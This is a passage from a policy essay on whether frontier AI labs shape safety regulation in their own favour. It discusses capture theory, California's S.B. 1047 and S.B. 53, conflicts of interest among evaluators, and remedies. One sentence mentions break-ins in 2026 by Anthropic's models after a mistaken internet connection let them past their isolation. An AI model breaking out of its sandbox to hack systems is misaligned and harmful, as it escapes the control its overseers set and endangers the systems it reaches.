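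Recognizing a mechanism also took considerable judgment. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This method is reasonable, but another pair of readers might have reached different results.

Many of the instances have little to do with who defines AI safety. In some of the most common, companies ignored or stretched existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labor. Breaking copyright law may well be bad behavior, but it doesn't amount to capturing a regulator.

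Birhane and colleagues found 11 arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. Nearly all are reasons to regulate less or later, such as that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or lets other countries get ahead. None is a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The argument closest to the charge against frontier labs is the one for self-regulation, in which companies accept the need for rules but prefer voluntary pledges. It was one of the less common arguments. In this coverage, at least, the industry mostly sought influence by playing down the need for rules.

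### Strict rules or weak ones

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns of the danger Stigler described. According to the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, AI safety has enormous potential for capture because powerful organizations can use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The likely harms, according to the site's summary, are entrenched incumbents, less competition and unfair barriers for small developers. Public support for regulating AI, which ranges from 62% to 79% in surveys, doesn't protect the process from companies that want to exploit it. Metcalf also reviews several proposed remedies and, by the site's account, finds them inadequate.

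Open-source developers extend this argument beyond market share. They say that if regulators conclude that powerful models are too dangerous to release, the public will get only a restricted chat interface, while people inside the companies keep full access. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that this would concentrate power in groups that can afford to train such models or are willing to steal them.

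R Street, a free-market think tank, explains how sincere people can contribute to capture. It compares AI safety advocates to the "Baptists" in an old theory about alcohol laws. Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competition. The theory can apply even if the two groups never meet and the Baptists are right about drinking.

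The laws that have passed show little evidence of this kind of capture. Only three interviews in Wei and colleagues' study touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and one economist thought regulatory barriers mattered little when a training run might cost a billion dollars. The state laws put their heavier duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, the opposite of what an incumbent would ask for. A licensing system would fit the theory much better, but no American legislature has yet created one for frontier models.

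Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, are more worried about weak rules. They borrow from the legal scholar Tim Wu the idea that a company can use technology to escape an existing law or to influence a future one. They think AI companies use safety evaluations to influence future laws, in a loop:

1. Companies present their tests as rigorous, so officials can rely on voluntary safety frameworks built around them.
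2. Companies also present the science of testing as young, so it is too soon for binding rules.
3. Governments and universities respond by doing more research on testing.
4. That research makes the tests look more respectable, and the voluntary frameworks with them.

Critics quote a 2024 letter about California's S.B. 1047 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." They also quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its new safety policy would not "alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products." They compare the situation to that of the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which had a strong incentive to please the banks that paid them.

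Yew and Judge have found a real tension. If a test is good enough to justify releasing a model, a company should need a good reason why a regulator can't use it to block one. One such reason is that the best test available this year can still be a poor choice for a statute that may last twenty years. The independent experts who advised Governor Newsom also thought the science lacked rigor, so the argument isn't just an industry excuse. Amodei also saw benefits in "pushing AI companies to invest in developing this science," so his letter wasn't simply a request to be left alone.

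Yew and Judge claim only that evaluations can serve two purposes at once, not that they are useless. To show that the loop worked, they would need to find a legislator who gave up support for a stricter rule because of the labs' claims about testing. They do offer one small example of an official body repeating a company's account of its own safety. Documents from the European Parliament's archives state that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, "ensures" that a model follows its rules, which is a much stronger claim than researchers who work on the method would make.

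### The charge in four steps

Put together, the critics' case against the frontier labs runs as follows:

1. Labs name the risks that matter.
2. They design the tests for those risks.
3. They set the thresholds, and officials then judge them by whether they kept to their own thresholds.
4. Harms that AI is already causing drop out of the definition of safety.

Labs helped name the risks. Their employees wrote much of the 2023 paper that proposed dangerous capability tests, and OpenAI publicly discussed models that copy themselves before most governments had considered the idea. But people outside the labs helped too. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, 15 of whom had no stated tie to an AI company. METR is a nonprofit, and Yoshua Bengio has criticized the labs as well as advising governments.

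Critics answer that people can be less independent of companies than they seem. An academic told Wei and colleagues that, at one of the main AI ethics conferences, they stood in a circle of people who were very critical of corporate influence and found that a large share of them had been affiliated with DeepMind. The former congressional staffer said that companies don't need to pay anyone to change their mind, because they can give money and attention to people who already agree with them.

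Agreement between labs and outside experts is hard to interpret. If both say that AI could help someone build a weapon, the experts may have absorbed the labs' outlook, or both may have looked at the same evidence. Disagreements are more informative. Newsom's experts favored third-party evaluation, but the legislature left it out of the law. That suggests industry had more influence over the duties in the law than over the list of dangers.

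The labs' influence over the tests is easier to defend, because few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, and testers who don't know how to get the most out of one will underestimate it. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation in policy "inevitable and desirable" for this reason. Governments have also begun testing models, and some of their tests are secret, so labs can't fully control them.

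However, governments mostly adopted the labs' method rather than choosing their own. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, dismissed testing frontier models as useless for real safety. It recommended system safety, an approach engineers developed for automated equipment in aviation and nuclear power. Engineers using it examine how the whole arrangement around a machine, including its operators, connections and procedures, could fail.

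Calling the tests "useless" is too strong, since some have found dangerous abilities that developers then guarded against. But the recommendation looks better after the break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026. A test of the models' hacking skill would not have caught the mistaken internet connection that made the break-ins possible, though an engineer might have caught it by asking what would happen if the isolation failed.

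The point about thresholds is the hardest for the labs to answer, because the three state laws set no level of safety of their own. The best reply is that governments have changed the terms by making labs' promises enforceable. This is a full answer in Europe, at least on paper, since the Commission can also reject a threshold. It is only a partial answer in America, where a lab can still avoid breaking its standard by lowering it first.

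Jack Stilgoe, writing about AI's present harms in 2023, complained that Britain had let the industry set the agenda for the Bletchley summit. Two weeks after the summit, Crooked Timber (2023) made the same criticism, arguing that the summit's idea of safety ignored present harms in favor of threats hundreds of years away. Its examples were AI systems that had mistakenly denied people state benefits, produced hate speech, and mistranslated refugees' testimony, causing the refugees to lose their asylum claims.

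The date was wrong even then, because Amodei had told the Senate that summer to expect serious biological risks within two or three years. But the examples still deserve an answer. A refugee who loses an asylum claim because of a bad machine translation has suffered a failure of AI safety in any ordinary sense, and none of the American frontier AI laws would help.

Whether the labs caused this is a separate question. A legislature can regulate both catastrophes and translation, as the EU does. To show that work on catastrophes crowded out work on present harms, critics would need a case in which officials with limited time or money gave up the second to make room for the first. Britain may be one. The government's AI institute included bias in its early plans and tests. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, said it would not focus on bias, and announced an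 agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The timing raises suspicion of the lab's influence, but the new American administration was also hostile to work on bias, and Britain wanted good relations with it. The government therefore had reasons for the change that didn't depend on any lab.

### S.B. 1047

Most of the AI industry fought S.B. 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols much like those some labs already had. If labs had captured the definition of safety, they might have been expected to welcome the bill.

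OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024 and argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. According to Yew and Judge, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, published a statement against it and asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended. The legislature then dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic had wanted both changes, and it told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

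This is fairly good evidence for the kind of capture that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, in which industry gets weak rules or none, but poor evidence for Stigler's kind. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, describes a similar case in Europe, where OpenAI lobbied the EU not to classify its GPT models as high-risk, a label that would have brought strict legal requirements. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

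Anthropic's amendments are the clearest example, because the changes closely followed its requests. It is harder to say whether they hurt the public. If the state can sue only after a disaster, the lawsuit comes too late to prevent it. But Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials enforcing specific precautions in advance could easily choose the wrong ones. A reasonable legislator could have accepted that argument. The veto is weaker evidence still, since some academics and members of Congress had also asked Newsom to reject the bill.

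If critics treat a lab's support for a law as an attempt to keep out competitors, and its opposition as an attempt to escape regulation, they will find capture whatever the lab does. An accusation of capture is meaningful only if the critic says in advance what a good law would contain, then checks whether industry moved the text towards that standard or away from it.

### Who accuses the labs

Several of the loudest accusers also have money at stake. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta was releasing its models openly at the time and stood to lose if governments restricted such releases.

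Andreessen Horowitz had warned politicians about capture by the big labs, but it later joined a founder of one in spending money on politics. Birhane and colleagues name the firm and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the founders of a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

Accusations of capture can be used to remove rules. Wei and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where claims that regulators were captured helped justify deregulating taxis and ride-hailing. Carpenter and Moss likewise observed that people who allege capture often want to abolish the agency rather than repair it.

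The accusers may still be right. A startup investor may be the first to notice a rule that hurts startups, just as a lab may be the first to notice a dangerous capability, so officials should check the claims of both.

### California's rule against the definition

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework is the best American rule for testing the two-part definition, because its origins are well documented. The answer depends on which part of the rule is tested.

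| Part of S.B. 53 | Did industry influence it? | Is the public worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish a framework and follow it | Partly. Legislators copied company practice, but a nonprofit had the idea and advocacy groups sponsored the bill. | No. Without the law, the same promises would be voluntary. |
| No outside evaluator has to check | Probably. Legislators removed the duty during a lobbying campaign. | Probably. The governor's own experts had stressed such checks. |
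| No minimum level of safety | Possibly. Newsom had already vetoed a bill that demanded reasonable care. | Disputed. A standard might prevent disasters or might lock in bad tests. |

The framework duty therefore isn't capture. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies like their existing practices to become law, because they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have had that advantage, but a benefit to a company isn't in itself a harm to the public. In this case, competitors had to start publishing safety policies, which most people would consider an improvement.

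Removing the evaluator comes much closer to capture. Industry lobbied, the text changed in its favor, and the change made it harder for anyone to find out whether companies keep their word. New York also dropped a similar duty, so there is something of a pattern, as Carpenter and Moss require. But there is no proof that the lobbying caused the change. Newsom had already vetoed one AI safety bill, and its author may have removed the evaluator to avoid a second veto. If Newsom was himself responding to the companies, they would have influenced the change indirectly, but that would also need to be shown.

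In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes avoiding the argument over what the public interest is by reading it from the laws that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency is then captured when industry gets it to serve the companies' interests instead of the statute's goals. This test works well for judging a regulator but badly for judging S.B. 53 itself, because the companies are accused of influencing the statute, which the test would use as its standard.

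The test can still be applied to enforcement, where California does not look captured so far. Its Attorney General has already investigated and sued OpenAI.

### Remedies

Governments could do more of the testing themselves. Wei and colleagues call for more technical expertise in government, and mention full funding for NIST as one way to reduce its reliance on industry. Officials who have run a test are much harder to mislead about the result. But they need access to the models, which in Britain and America still depends largely on the companies' consent. Governments would also need to offer testers salaries that compete with the labs'. Many qualified candidates have worked at a lab or hope to. Officials could limit the jobs that staff take afterwards, though limits that are too strict will deter the best candidates.

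Technical staff can also change what a government is willing to do. The former congressional staffer thought offices with more expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean these offices make fewer mistakes or that they have learned to think like the industry. Who pays the staff also matters, because companies have funded jobs for technical staff in Congress.

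Licensed evaluators would let governments buy expertise without hiring the experts. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, with private regulators competing for business under government supervision. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later co-founded Anthropic, whose draft federal bill does not include licenses for evaluators.

The weakness is that the evaluator wants to keep its client, as Yew and Judge saw in credit ratings. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $10 million a year and is likely to stay for five more years, making it worth $50 million. If the evaluator fails a dangerous model, there is a 40% chance the lab will leave, so honesty costs the evaluator $20 million on average. If it passes the model and the government finds out, the evaluator loses a license worth $100 million. An evaluator that cares only about money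 will therefore be honest if the chance of discovery is above 20%.

Governments could check evaluators' work to make lax evaluations more likely to be discovered. They could also assign evaluators to labs, so that an evaluator wouldn't lose a client by failing its model. Even a small chance of discovery would then be enough to deter lax evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators but let labs choose among them, which would solve only part of the problem because evaluators could still lose clients by failing their models.

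How governments pay evaluators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study a market of private regulators, and finds that an obvious incentive, rewarding regulators only when they catch a company behaving unsafely, backfires. Companies learn how closely they are being watched and adjust, and regulators have little reason to invent better tests. It works better to pay regulators steadily and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. The study treats such markets as a complement to the government's own expertise, since someone in government has to be able to recognize when a regulator has missed something.

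Disclosure of contacts between labs and officials would be much cheaper. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence, and one expected a register of meetings to help only slightly. But disclosure would make capture easier to prove or rule out. Legislators could publish any draft text they receive from a company, with the date. The public could read the bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 only because somebody leaked it. If all such drafts were public, outsiders could compare them with the final law instead of guessing at a company's influence from similar phrases.

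The timing of consultation matters as much as its openness. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone has drafted a proposal may be the most important, because that is when officials decide how to frame the problem. Most public consultations come later. Inviting civil society in earlier would slow the process, which is a serious drawback in a field where a law can be out of date in two years.

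Independent research needs money and computing power that don't come from the labs. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for an AI Safety Fund that gives grants to outside researchers. Even if those researchers are honest, the companies can influence which questions get asked. Public computing facilities and legal rights of access to models would help. Replacing the labs with a single foundation would not help much, because researchers would then have to please a different funder.

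Even research on capture comes from a small community. Wei and colleagues thank Markus Anderljung for his feedback, and he also helped define "frontier model" and draft the EU code. This isn't improper, but it shows why shared outlook is the hardest form of influence to counter. Many of the interviewees thought targeted remedies for it were hopeless. Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and making them aware of the danger.

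All these remedies depend on governments wanting them. Birhane and colleagues doubt that governments do, because they found officials repeating the industry's arguments. They put more hope in journalism, lawsuits, unions and public campaigns, and point to activists who in 2021 pushed the United States into supporting a temporary waiver of patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines, despite the drug companies' opposition. People have organized similar campaigns over AI data centers and copyright, where they can see what they stand to lose. It will be harder to organize protests over where to set a biological weapons threshold.
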